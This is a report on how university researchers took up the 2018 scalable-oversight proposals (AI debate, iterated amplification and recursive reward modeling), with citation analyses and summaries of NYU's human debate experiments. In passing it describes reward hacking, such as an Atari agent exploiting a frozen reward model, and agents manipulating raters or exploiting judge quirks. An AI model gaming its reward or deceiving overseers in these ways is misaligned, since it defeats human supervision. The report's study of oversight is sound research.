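# How academic machine learning received the 2018 papers on amplification, debate and reward modeling

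## The three 2018 papers and the readers they addressed

Scalable oversight is AI research on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks whose results they cannot reliably judge unaided. Its best-known proposals come from three 2018 papers. *AI safety via debate*, published in May by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of the AI company OpenAI, proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, published in October by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, described iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it up and giving the parts to copies of a model, and the model learns to imitate the result. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, published in November by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google's laboratory DeepMind, set out a research programme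 for using a user's feedback to learn what that user wants.

All three papers appeared on arXiv, an open server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, and all three are structured like ordinary machine-learning papers. Their authors also belonged to the safety community, a much smaller network of researchers, funders and forums organised around reducing severe risks from advanced AI. Whether university researchers outside that community had a reason to read the papers depends a good deal on what the authors proposed and how they presented it.

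### A missing training signal

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can compute it for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling images or driving well. But no person can take in enough to tell a good transit system design from a bad one, and they saw no general method for tasks like this. Waiting to see how the transit system turns out would delay each data point by ten years. An agent trained on a stand-in such as user satisfaction may, if it optimizes that measure hard enough, learn to make the system merely look good or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

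If a city asks an AI system for a transit plan and gets several hundred pages back, an official can read any one page and check a sum on it, but cannot tell whether the plan as a whole is good.

In iterated amplification, a person judging a plan splits the question into parts, such as what the plan will cost, whom it serves badly and what could go wrong. A copy of the model answers each part, and she combines the answers into a verdict. The model then trains on the question and the verdict so that it can produce a verdict of that quality directly, and she repeats the process with the improved model. In the first rounds the model's answers are random, so she is in effect working alone. The model first learns to answer the questions she can answer without help, then slightly harder ones, and so on. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers,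 and it generates most of the training data. Christiano and colleagues write H for the person, X for the model and Amplifyᴴ(X) for the person working with several copies of X. X learns to predict what Amplifyᴴ(X) would answer, and that target improves as X does. The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone, even if the gain is small and the splitting is wasteful.

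In a debate over the same plan, one model might tell the official to build and the other tell her not to. They take turns making short statements. The second model attacks the budget, the first defends it, and the second narrows the attack to the tunnelling costs and then to one figure on one page. The official only has to judge that figure. She then names a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so the models improve by playing against copies of themselves. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than maintaining one. A debate follows only one line of argument about the plan, but each debater steers towards the opponent's weakest point, so in principle a flaw anywhere in the plan should come out. The 2018 proposal allows both models to defend the same answer. In their experiments, Irving, Christiano and Amodei forced one model to lie to test whether honesty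 wins.

Reward modeling starts with plans the official can judge. She gives feedback on them, a reward model learns to predict her verdicts, and an agent learns to write plans that the reward model scores highly. The agent learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error, guided by a numerical reward). The reward model and the agent are trained at the same time, so she can correct the reward model when the agent finds a loophole in it. She needs help to judge the plan of several hundred pages, so Leike and colleagues make the procedure recursive. She first trains an assistant on a narrower job whose results she can judge, such as finding the worst weakness in a plan, and then uses that assistant to help her score the work of the next, more capable agent. She only has to evaluate work, not demonstrate how to reason about transit. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistant's mistakes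 grow from one agent to the next or whether training can dampen them.

The case for expecting debate and recursive reward modeling to reach beyond what the official could check herself rests on an analogy with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they take to solve. A judge who only checks finished answers corresponds to the class NP, where the question is whether some plan x passes her check φ(x). With a critic, the question becomes whether some plan x survives every criticism y, or ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). Each further round adds another quantifier. With perfect players and a judge who works in polynomial time (time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem), debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which researchers believe to be far larger than NP. Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledge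 that the argument leaves out a great deal, since it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge makes no errors.

### What a machine-learning reader would have found

Christiano and colleagues begin with the training signal and give two reasons for wanting a better one, first that machine learning could take on new tasks and second safety. They describe Expert Iteration and AlphaZero as the closest relatives of their method. In these methods for board games, a search procedure finds better moves than the neural network alone, and the network then learns to copy the search. Amplification keeps that loop but replaces the search with a person assisted by helpers. It also has no external objective like the rules of Go, which determine who won. The standard for a good transit plan, for example, exists only in how the person splits the question and weighs the answers.

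The experiments would have looked familiar too. They consist of five puzzles. In one, the model sees a permutation σ of up to 64 items and has to say where an item lands after many applications of it. The splitting rule is σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), so a question about 32 steps becomes two successive questions about 16. On all five puzzles the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of splitting, whereas ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of correct examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting and no person took part, and Christiano and colleagues say that the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. The experiments gave readers decent evidence that the training loop is stable, but none about the human part of the proposal,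 which is what makes it a proposal about oversight.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote for a more mixed readership. Their main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, and each claimed a digit, one of them falsely. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the honest player won 88.9% of the time when the six pixels were chosen in debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain depended on making the liar commit to one false digit in advance. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the honest player's rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The players were untrained search programs of the kind that play Go, and neither could lie about a pixel, whereas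 debaters using language can make false statements. The researchers also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, but they played it only informally. Much of the rest of the paper discusses whether human judges believe whatever suits them, whether they could follow a long argument, and what debate might learn from law courts. These questions were relevant to psychologists as well, though the paper took the form of a machine-learning preprint.

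Leike and colleagues report no new experiments. They use the terms of reinforcement learning throughout, starting with Atari and StarCraft and defining the alignment problem as a decision process that lacks a reward function. They assume that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They concede that the second assumption fails for a yes-or-no question, but argue that it holds if the user also wants an explanation. They list five obstacles and ten approaches to them, including adversarial training, uncertainty estimates and model-based reinforcement learning, which many people already worked on. They also show how researchers can start easily, by hiding a game's score from the agent and using it to generate artificial feedback. To show what can go wrong, they reprint an earlier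 Atari result in which an agent learned to exploit a frozen reward model, so that the model's scores rose while the real game score collapsed. They are unsure whether anyone can prevent this in practice, and write that this may be the approach's greatest weakness.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" also narrows the problem to one agent and one user. It excludes the questions of whose preferences should count and how to trade off one person's against another's, which it calls the "preference payload". This made the problem look like engineering and gave researchers in ethics or social choice little to work on.

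### Preprints, and what their authors claimed for them

None of the three papers seems to have appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The ADS bibliographic database files *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* under arXiv e-prints, with machine learning and artificial intelligence among its subject headings. *Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, still cites the debate paper as an arXiv preprint. Irving, Christiano and Amodei cited the amplification paper as "in review" in May 2018, five months before it reached arXiv, so it had apparently been submitted somewhere. No accepted version or public reviews have come to light, and it is unclear whether the paper was rejected or withdrawn.

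All three teams made modest claims for their work. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a blog post that accompanied the paper, Christiano and Amodei describe the idea as in its "very early stages" and explain that they are presenting it at this point because it might prove scalable. They had left real people out of the training because people introduce complications, and planned to include them later. The post ends by inviting interested readers to consider joining OpenAI, so it was written partly for potential colleagues. Irving, Christiano and Amodei say that debate in natural language is only a proposal. Leike and colleagues describe their research direction as "shovel-ready" for experiments, but warn against reading it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. For debate, at least, the caution still seems justified. *An alignment safety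 case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists research problems that remain to be solved before the method could support a compelling argument that a system is safe.

Both academic and alignment audiences heard about the papers early. On 9 May 2018 Beth Barnes, then at the University of Cambridge, gave a seminar on the debate proposal in the university's engineering department, titled *AI Safety via Debate*. The seminar brought the proposal to a university audience within days of the paper's release, though Barnes would later write up debate research with Christiano. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest for people who follow alignment research, included the reward modeling paper in its highlights, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, interviewed Irving about debate on its podcast.

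### A thread about what was new

Even readers who followed the field closely had trouble telling the proposals apart. In November 2018, a user called Vika posted the reward modeling paper on LessWrong, a forum that many in the safety community use (Vika, *New safety research agenda*, 2018). Another user, Wei Dai, asked whether its agenda was a subset of Christiano's. When someone pointed out that the DeepMind group had linked to amplification, he asked what was new, since Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively.

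Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure" how the two related, and that other people also seemed to struggle with Christiano's agenda. While developing recursive reward modeling, his group had taken amplification to mean something quite different, namely training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning step by step. It now seemed to him that debate, recursive reward modeling and even AlphaGo all counted as amplification, and he could not see what didn't count. Another commenter asked how adding 1+2+3+4 by splitting the sum would fit the paper's formula with alternating quantifiers. Leike explained that the question mixed up two methods. Splitting the task is part of imitating an expert, whereas in recursive reward modeling one agent proposes a plan, another proposes the plan's largest weakness, and the person judges the plan with that weakness in mind.

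Christiano defined iterated amplification more exactly, as any procedure that alternates between making an agent more capable, usually by letting it call on copies of itself, and training an efficient agent to match the result. Recursive reward modeling fits that definition. Debate does not appear to, though he and Irving expected that either both debate and amplification would work or neither would. He had meant the concept as an "analysis tool rather than a flag planting exercise", and worried that he had made it harder for others to get credit for ideas that fit it. He also called the complexity analogy loose, because training does not find the best answer at each step.

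Wei Dai's second complaint concerned the single user whom Leike and colleagues take as given. He argued that people judge sensibly only within a narrow range of situations, and that a powerful agent could push its user well outside that range. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it was out of scope. Wei Dai doubted that one could define alignment to a single user without addressing it.

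Christiano also wrote in the thread that, as he understood it, the DeepMind group had arrived at recursive reward modeling "mostly independently", and that training methods would likely take the form of amplification even if nobody read his work. Because of such *parallel development*, in which others reach a similar method without visibly relying on the earlier paper, similarity between a later technique and one of the 2018 proposals is weak evidence of borrowing. Citations are better evidence, but many are *passing citations*, which name a paper as background without using or testing its method. For example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) cites all three papers together as prior work confined mainly to theory and toy problems, then reports a different experiment in which weak models supervise strong ones.

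A *substantive use* implements, tests, extends or argues against what a paper proposed. For example, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models the debate game formally. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras object that the original scheme could require the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and they design protocols that avoid this. A citation, even a substantive one, does not always come from a new reader. Irving helped write the original debate paper, and Leike, who helped write the 2018 reward modeling paper, also co-wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

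## Citation counts, surveys and university courses

This report has no reliable, dated citation counts from Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex for any of the three papers, so it can't compare their citations with those of a well-known machine-learning paper from 2018. Aggregator sites give totals for the debate paper, but these are undated and disagree with each other. The available evidence of how many people took up the papers is indirect, and most of it comes from people who tried to list or map AI safety research as a whole.

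### What a count would hide

Even an accurate total would mix passing mentions with substantial use. Burns and colleagues name all three papers in one sentence, which adds one citation to each, as much as a paper reporting a year of tests of debate would add. Their paper also comes from OpenAI, the laboratory behind two of the three. They cite other papers for experiments on human supervision of present-day models. A citation to the reward modeling paper is therefore weak evidence that anyone used the method, and people who did use it could cite the experiments instead.

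The field also grew. If the number of AI safety papers doubles and the debate paper's yearly citations double too, the same share of authors is citing it as before. Many more researchers began working on language models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so a rise in citations from then on could be due solely to the larger number of researchers.

The field's average citation count is not much help in judging a single paper, because a few papers have enormous totals. *The state of global AI safety research*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, puts the average safety article at 33 citations, against 16 for AI articles overall. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, report more than 6,000 citations for a 2015 paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as subtly altered photographs,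 that cause a neural network to fail. If the debate paper had 100 citations, it would have about three times ETO's average but only about a sixtieth of the 2015 paper's total.

Riedel and Deibel (2020) collected Google Scholar citation counts for safety papers in their *TAI safety bibliographic database*. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, roughly AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors assess the organisations that work on its safety, and they aimed to cover nearly all of the roughly 360 formal papers and reports those organisations had produced since 2016. Their software recorded each paper's total citations but not their dates, so the database has no counts by year. They also warned that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper.

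The larger problem here is that Riedel and Deibel excluded any paper that its authors would probably have written without a concern for transformative AI. That rule would leave out work by a language researcher who borrowed debate only to get more accurate answers, even though such work would show that the proposal had spread. A researcher also complained in the comments that the database contained AugMix, a paper on robust image recognition with co-authors at DeepMind, but not another paper from the same year by the same first author, Dan Hendrycks, which had four times as many citations and no DeepMind co-authors. Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations rather than large ones, since he and Deibel found papers mainly by asking those organisations and by reading review articles.

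The database contains a hint of outside interest. Among technical safety papers in traditional formats, those with no tie to a safety organisation rose from 19 of 92 in 2019 to 32 of 82 in 2020. But Riedel and Deibel's coverage of other organisations was patchy, they could not explain why the total fell in 2020, and they advise against drawing strong conclusions from any of the data. The numbers also cover all of technical safety, so even with better coverage they would be poor evidence about the three 2018 papers.

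### Surveys and maps of the field

Academic surveys could show whether researchers came to regard the proposals as basic literature in the field. In February 2020 Juric and colleagues, in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, observed that survey papers existed but that nobody had studied the research quantitatively. Several people have done so since, but their methods mostly make it hard to pick out the 2018 papers.

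In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) carried out a systematic review, using a fixed procedure to find papers instead of choosing ones they knew. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, because these cover many disciplines besides computer science. Such a search is likely to miss papers that exist only on arXiv, as all three 2018 papers seem to. To find important work that had not been peer reviewed, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used snowball sampling, following citations from 11 papers that they considered highly influential in AI safety. The 2018 papers would most likely have had to enter the review this way, either among those 11 or through a citation link to one of them. The review also excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, so, like Riedel and Deibel's database, it would miss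 papers that borrowed the 2018 ideas without stating that motivation.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers, compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers on AI ethics. The ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they write, and its newest research often appears as preprints and blog posts. So they took 383 safety papers from the earlier review and collected another 1,397 from a list of laboratories and individual researchers, including OpenAI and DeepMind. This is a sensible way to find preprints, but a paper from OpenAI can enter the sample even if nobody else read it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also worked from titles and abstracts, which showed that safety and ethics researchers share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but not who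 cited whom. They warn that when two groups pursue separate agendas, one can rediscover the other's concepts without citing them. If that has happened with debate or amplification, citation counts would not show it.

Toner and Acharya come closest to the question because they worked from citations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also at Georgetown, maintains a map of science that groups publications into clusters by their citation links. Toner and Acharya looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a system learns what its objective should be). A keyword search produced 42 candidates. They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, then to eight after estimating from random samples how many papers in each cluster were relevant. Those eight clusters held 15,197 papers, while the map's AI clusters held more than 1.9 million, so safety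 made up less than 1% of AI research by this measure, compared with ETO's estimate of 2%.

The reward learning category, where one would expect to find "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling", consisted of three clusters of human–robot interaction research, with about 4,000 papers in total. Their most-cited works were a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations and two papers, from 2000 and 2004, on inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Toner and Acharya had the impression that much of this research served purposes other than safety, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind cite all three older works, drawing on nearly two decades of academic research into how machines can learn rewards from people. The study offers no sign that the roboticists read the DeepMind paper.

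None of the three 2018 papers is among the most-cited works that Toner and Acharya single out. Their absence would mean little on its own, but it is more significant because a fourth paper does appear.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei and Christiano wrote with four others, is the second most-cited work in an additional cluster on AI risk and the future of AI. It set out technical problems for machine-learning researchers, including scalable oversight. Its success suggests that authors from the safety community could reach a sizeable audience by writing for machine-learning researchers. But it had two more years than the 2018 papers to collect citations, and Toner and Acharya name only a handful of works per category.

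Toner and Acharya's search keywords included "human feedback" and "scalable supervision", but not the 2018 proposals of debate, amplification or reward modeling. They say some research on reward learning may be in ordinary reinforcement-learning clusters, which they did not count. They also used a version of the map from before August 2021, so their results predate the surge of interest in language models.

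The papers' arXiv categories may have affected who came across them. Christiano and colleagues listed theirs under machine learning and artificial intelligence, and Leike and colleagues added neural and evolutionary computing. Neither group chose the categories for language, human–computer interaction or computers and society. A researcher who skimmed the new machine-learning listings could have seen both papers on the day they appeared, but a language researcher who followed only the language listing would have had to learn of them elsewhere.

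### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship is a cruder sign of contact between research communities than citation, but it is easier to interpret. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, chose it because people cite papers for many reasons, whereas writing a paper together requires collaboration. They gathered 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They filtered these by keyword and then with a language model, which left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics by 20,690 authors. They classed each paper as safety, ethics or mixed according to its keywords, and each author according to their papers.

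Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1% of collaborations joined people from the same group, a measure called homophily. A chain of at most five co-authorships could connect 16.9% of the pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, against 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. So the separation is real, but the gap is not huge, and 51% of these authors had keywords from both fields in their work.

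Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everybody.

The 2018 papers predate this sample, which would have excluded them anyway because they were preprints. The study also compares safety with ethics, not with the rest of machine learning. Roytburg and Miller excluded about 94% of the papers they gathered because those papers concerned neither subject, but the researchers who wrote them are a large part of the academic readership this report covers. The divide between safety and ethics is consistent with the decision by Leike and colleagues to leave out the question of whose preferences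 count, but it is not evidence that their decision caused the divide.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller sketch the history of AI safety, trace scalable oversight to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and suggest that it has something in common with work on accountability in AI ethics, since both deal with reliable human supervision. None of their 58 references is to any of the three 2018 papers. In this case at least, the name of the problem reached academic authors without the best-known proposals for solving it.

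### Traces of teaching

There is little evidence that university courses taught these papers. A copy of the reward modeling paper by Leike and colleagues is in a folder called "readings" on a computer science website at the University of Utah, so somebody there probably recommended it to students or colleagues. The file has no course name or date, and the folder could equally belong to a reading group. A dated syllabus would be much better evidence, particularly one from 2019 or 2020, before language models made alignment a popular subject.

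The amplification paper by Christiano and colleagues has a clearer place in teaching, but outside universities. AI Safety Fundamentals, a set of courses from the safety community, includes a recording of the paper in its materials. People who take these courses are usually already interested in AI safety, whereas an academic format might have been expected to bring in new readers.

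## Language researchers' first tests of debate, 2019–2022

In February 2019 Irving and Askell, two researchers at OpenAI, appealed directly to academics outside machine learning in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that nobody knew whether people were good enough judges for debate to work, and that machine-learning researchers lacked the training to find out. Language models of the time could not hold a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as both debaters and the judge, which required no knowledge of machine learning. Distill, an online machine-learning journal, published the article after review.

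### What the experiments were supposed to look like

Irving and Askell wanted to know whether, for a given task and judge, the *winning* strategy is honest. If two people picked at random debate and the honest one wins, the other may just be a poor liar, and someone with more practice might have fooled the judge. So the debaters have to become skilled at debate before researchers measure the judge's performance.

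Debate also needs a suitable task, one where the debaters know more than the judge, the wrong answer is plausible, and the judge has some facts to check. A complete proof of the right answer must also be too long for the debate, or one side could simply write it out. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct the mistakes of judges above some threshold of ability and magnify the biases of those below it, though they called this only an intuition. They hoped that selection and practice would produce "superjudges", like the amateur "superforecasters" who predict world events better than many professionals. They also said that a negative result would be valuable, because it would leave more time to try something else.

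The OpenAI debate project's own trials were informal. In one, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a technical question in front of a layperson, who believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question at the start, and the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Irving concluded on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that the judge probably needs to take part in the conversation, though two debates are too few to prove it. He also said that nobody on the project had experience of running human experiments of this kind.

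Few social scientists appear to have taken up the invitation. In the announcement accompanying the article, also called *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI mentioned a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, regular meetings since then, and plans to hire social scientists full time. Askell had made the same appeal to experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists and behavioural economists in 2018 at EA Global in London, a conference of the effective altruism movement, which overlaps heavily with the safety community. The first follow-up came from OpenAI, where a team worked on debate with human participants in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues name four main researchers, two of whom had co-written the 2018 paper.

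The university researchers who ran experiments in these years worked on language processing, mostly at New York University (NYU). They were probably not responding to Irving and Askell's appeal, since their first paper cites it only in passing and the next two cite only the 2018 proposal.

### Debating with quotations

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment similar to the 2018 debate experiment on handwritten digits, but with sentences in place of pixels. They worked at NYU and Facebook AI Research, with funding from US government research programmes, eBay and NVIDIA, and published at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. They thanked Irving for his comments, along with David Krueger, a co-author of the 2018 reward modeling paper.

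The questions came from RACE and DREAM, two collections of English exams for Chinese students. Each question has four possible answers in RACE and three in DREAM, and teachers had made the wrong answers plausible, so there was usually some argument for them. Each judge was a model trained to answer such questions from a passage. The best judges used BERT, a language model from Google, and answered 65.4% or 69.4% of the RACE questions correctly when given the whole passage, depending on the size of the model.

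Each possible answer then got its own agent, which picked sentences from the passage to convince the judge of that answer. If p(i | E) is the probability that the judge gives to answer i after reading the sentences E, the agent for answer i added to E the sentence s that maximized p(i | E ∪ {s}), then repeated the process. Some agents found s by trying every sentence on the judge. Others, also based on BERT, learned to predict how the judge would react, which they could do without knowing the right answers.

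Perez and colleagues first showed people a question, the possible answers and one sentence, but not the passage. On RACE, people chose the answer that the sentence was meant to support 42.0% of the time when the best learned agent picked the sentence, and 41.6% when another person picked it. With no sentence, the rate was 25%. The learned agent also did better than an agent that searched by trying sentences on the same judge model (38.4%). Perez and colleagues suggest that the search sometimes found sentences that exploited a quirk of the model and meant little to people. If so, this is a small example of how debate could go badly wrong, since its players also get better at pleasing one particular judge.

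A sentence supporting an answer made people more likely to choose it, whether it was right or wrong, though the increase in percentage points was larger for right answers. When people saw the best agent's sentence, a genuine quotation shown without its context, the rate at which they chose a right answer rose from 52.5% to 74.6%, and the rate for a given wrong answer roughly doubled, from 15.8% to 31.1%.

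In another test, people read the sentences from all the competing agents together, about a fifth of the passage. They got 73.2% of the RACE questions and 83.8% of the DREAM questions right, compared with 82.3% and 93.0% for people who read everything. People who instead read the sentences worded most similarly to the question, with no agents arguing, got 69.7% and 79.1%, so competition added only about four points. That is probably an overestimate, because the comparison uses the best of eight agents on each set of just 100 questions.

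Model judges benefited as well. One trained only on short passages answered 44.1% of questions about long passages correctly when it read them whole, and up to 50.2% when it read only the sentences the agents had selected. With random sentences, it scored 44.7%. A judge trained on middle-school exams improved from 50.7% to 53.0% on high-school exams.

Perez and colleagues kept several parts of the 2018 design: opposing sides, a judge who sees only some of the evidence, and a rule that the evidence must be real. But their agents could not argue in their own words, so they could neither lie nor rebut anything, although in one version each agent took account of what the others had already quoted. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed that agents improve by playing against copies of themselves, but these agents did not. Perez and colleagues also had a different goal, better question answering,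 and credited research on interpreting neural networks as their inspiration. Their discussion of related work has two sentences on debate. They had talked to Irving, so they seem unlikely to have developed the idea independently, but a language researcher could easily have read the whole paper without realising that debate was a proposal for supervising AI.

### Debating with written arguments

Perez then worked with a group around Samuel Bowman, an NYU language researcher whom he had also thanked in 2019, on a study of arguments in ordinary prose. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) started from the problem that question-answering systems often give false answers that sound right. If a system argued for two different answers, perhaps its user could tell which argument was better. They cite the 2018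 debate paper for this idea. They hoped eventually to train models to write the arguments, but in this study people wrote them. Six of the seven authors were at NYU, and Harsh Trivedi was at Stony Brook University. Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Samsung, Apple and the US National Science Foundation funded the work, and the paper appeared at a workshop on learning from natural language.

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection that Bowman's group had made. Most of its texts are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, Parrish and colleagues kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. They hired 14 freelance writers through Upwork to read the stories and argue for the answers they were assigned. Each argument could be at most 500 characters long, with one to three short quotations. For each judge who chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned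 ten cents if it was right and fifty cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. Parrish and colleagues published 2,944 arguments about 112 stories, with half of the arguments supporting wrong answers.

The judges were 194 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had 90 seconds per question and were given the story alone, the story with both writers' quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations helped the judges, but adding the arguments did not help them further. In about half the questions, both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story had found the wrong answer tempting. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

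When Parrish and colleagues asked judges afterwards how they had worked, 51 of 91 said they had used the arguments. Another 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the beginning or stopped using them because they were too misleading. Judges also slightly preferred longer arguments, although length did not indicate which answer was right.

Parrish and colleagues suggested that one problem could be that the two writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so nobody pointed out the mistakes in them. They also disliked the time limit, but giving judges 120 seconds instead of 60 had made almost no difference in a pilot.

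Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) followed up the suggestion about independent arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired new freelancers (ten according to the main text, twelve according to the appendix) to write a rebuttal to each of the original arguments. The team was again from NYU and Stony Brook, but without Perez, and acknowledged no funders or advisers. The paper carries the name of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but does not indicate whether it was part of the main programme or a workshop.

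They also chose the judges more carefully, trying out 32 freelancers and keeping the best 16. Each judge had up to five minutes for a first verdict and up to five more for a second, after the rebuttals, and could look at the story both times. Judges could also abstain, and the payments made this worthwhile at first for anyone less than 60% sure of the answer, and later for anyone less than 75% sure. In the table below, verdicts that were neither right nor wrong were abstentions.

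| Verdict | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| First, abstaining pays below 60% | 74.8% right, 17.1% wrong | 72.8% right, 20.4% wrong |
| Second, abstaining pays below 60% | 74.8% right, 17.5% wrong | 72.2% right, 20.7% wrong |
| First, abstaining pays below 75% | 63.3% right, 13.7% wrong | 60.6% right, 13.3% wrong |
| Second, abstaining pays below 75% | 66.7% right, 13.7% wrong | 64.7% right, 13.3% wrong |

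None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. With 16 judges, the study could easily have missed a small effect in either direction, but a large benefit seems unlikely.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the questions were the reason. Some were about facts in the story, which put whoever argued for the wrong answer at a clear disadvantage. Others were about something like the story's mood, where both answers could be partly right, so no quotation could settle the matter. Bad writing does not seem to be the reason. Members of the team rated a sample of the arguments, and the averages were all above seven out of ten. Of the rebuttals, 90% of those for right answers and 85% of those for wrong ones responded to the argument they were attacking. The team concluded that debate may not suit reading comprehension, but left open whether it would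 help with highly technical questions.

### Did these studies test debate?

Parrish and colleagues' experiments were a weak test of debate by the standards that Irving and Askell had set out in 2019. The writers never practised against each other, they could not revise their arguments, and the judges could not ask questions. Each exchange ended after one or two turns. Parrish and colleagues said that their first study was not strong evidence against debate in general.

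But the reply is weaker than it seems. Irving had said on the podcast in 2019 that, at least in theory, a single counter-argument should already do better than a direct answer on some tasks, and the two-turn study came fairly close to testing that. Irving and Askell had also worried mainly about the opposite error, that people would lie badly and make debate look better than it was. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also suggests that short debates are not the problem. Its judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, and even in one-turn debates they became more accurate as training made the debaters stronger. So the lack of practice is a better objection to the two-turn study than its length.

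The judges' access to the story seems a more serious weakness. Someone who can skim the text and look up a quotation in context does not depend much on the debaters, and the judges in the second study answered correctly about three-quarters of the time without any arguments. In the 2018 proposal, debate is for cases where the judge would do poorly alone.

How to read these results also depends on what counts as debate. Parrish and colleagues treated the quotations as part of the baseline, but opposing writers had chosen them in order to win. In the digit experiment, the debate consisted entirely of evidence chosen by opposing players. By that definition, the first study has a positive result, the rise from 68.0% to 73.3%, and only the prose around the evidence failed to help. This would fit Perez and colleagues' findings. But the 2022 study did not compare these quotations with ones picked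 by a neutral reader, and in the 2019 experiments neutral selection did nearly as well.

### Bowman's "fork"

The NYU group kept working on debate after 2022. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk to an alignment workshop in December 2023, Bowman (2023) presented debate as the main research agenda he was pursuing with colleagues at NYU and the AI company Anthropic. He called the agenda a "fork" of older ideas in alignment, especially those in the 2018 debate paper, and credited Tamera Lanham of Anthropic with helping to write it up coherently. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) likewise traces the work to the original proposal and a newer agenda from NYU and Anthropic.

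The reasons for studying debate had changed by then. In 2022 the group wrote about people who use unreliable question-answering systems. Bowman still wanted reliable answers, but he also talked about AI systems that deliberately deceive people and models that learn from human feedback to tell users what they want to hear. He was now making the safety community's arguments to an audience that knew them.

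His version of debate also had much of what the 2022 studies lacked. The judge talks with both debaters and learns over many debates which verdicts were right. On the QuALITY questions, the judge sees only the excerpts of the story that the debaters choose. The first trials, with members of NYU's competitive debating team, gave better results than the studies with hired writers. In the talk, Bowman named Parrish as one of the people who built QuALITY but didn't mention the two null results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still cites one of them, the single-turn study.

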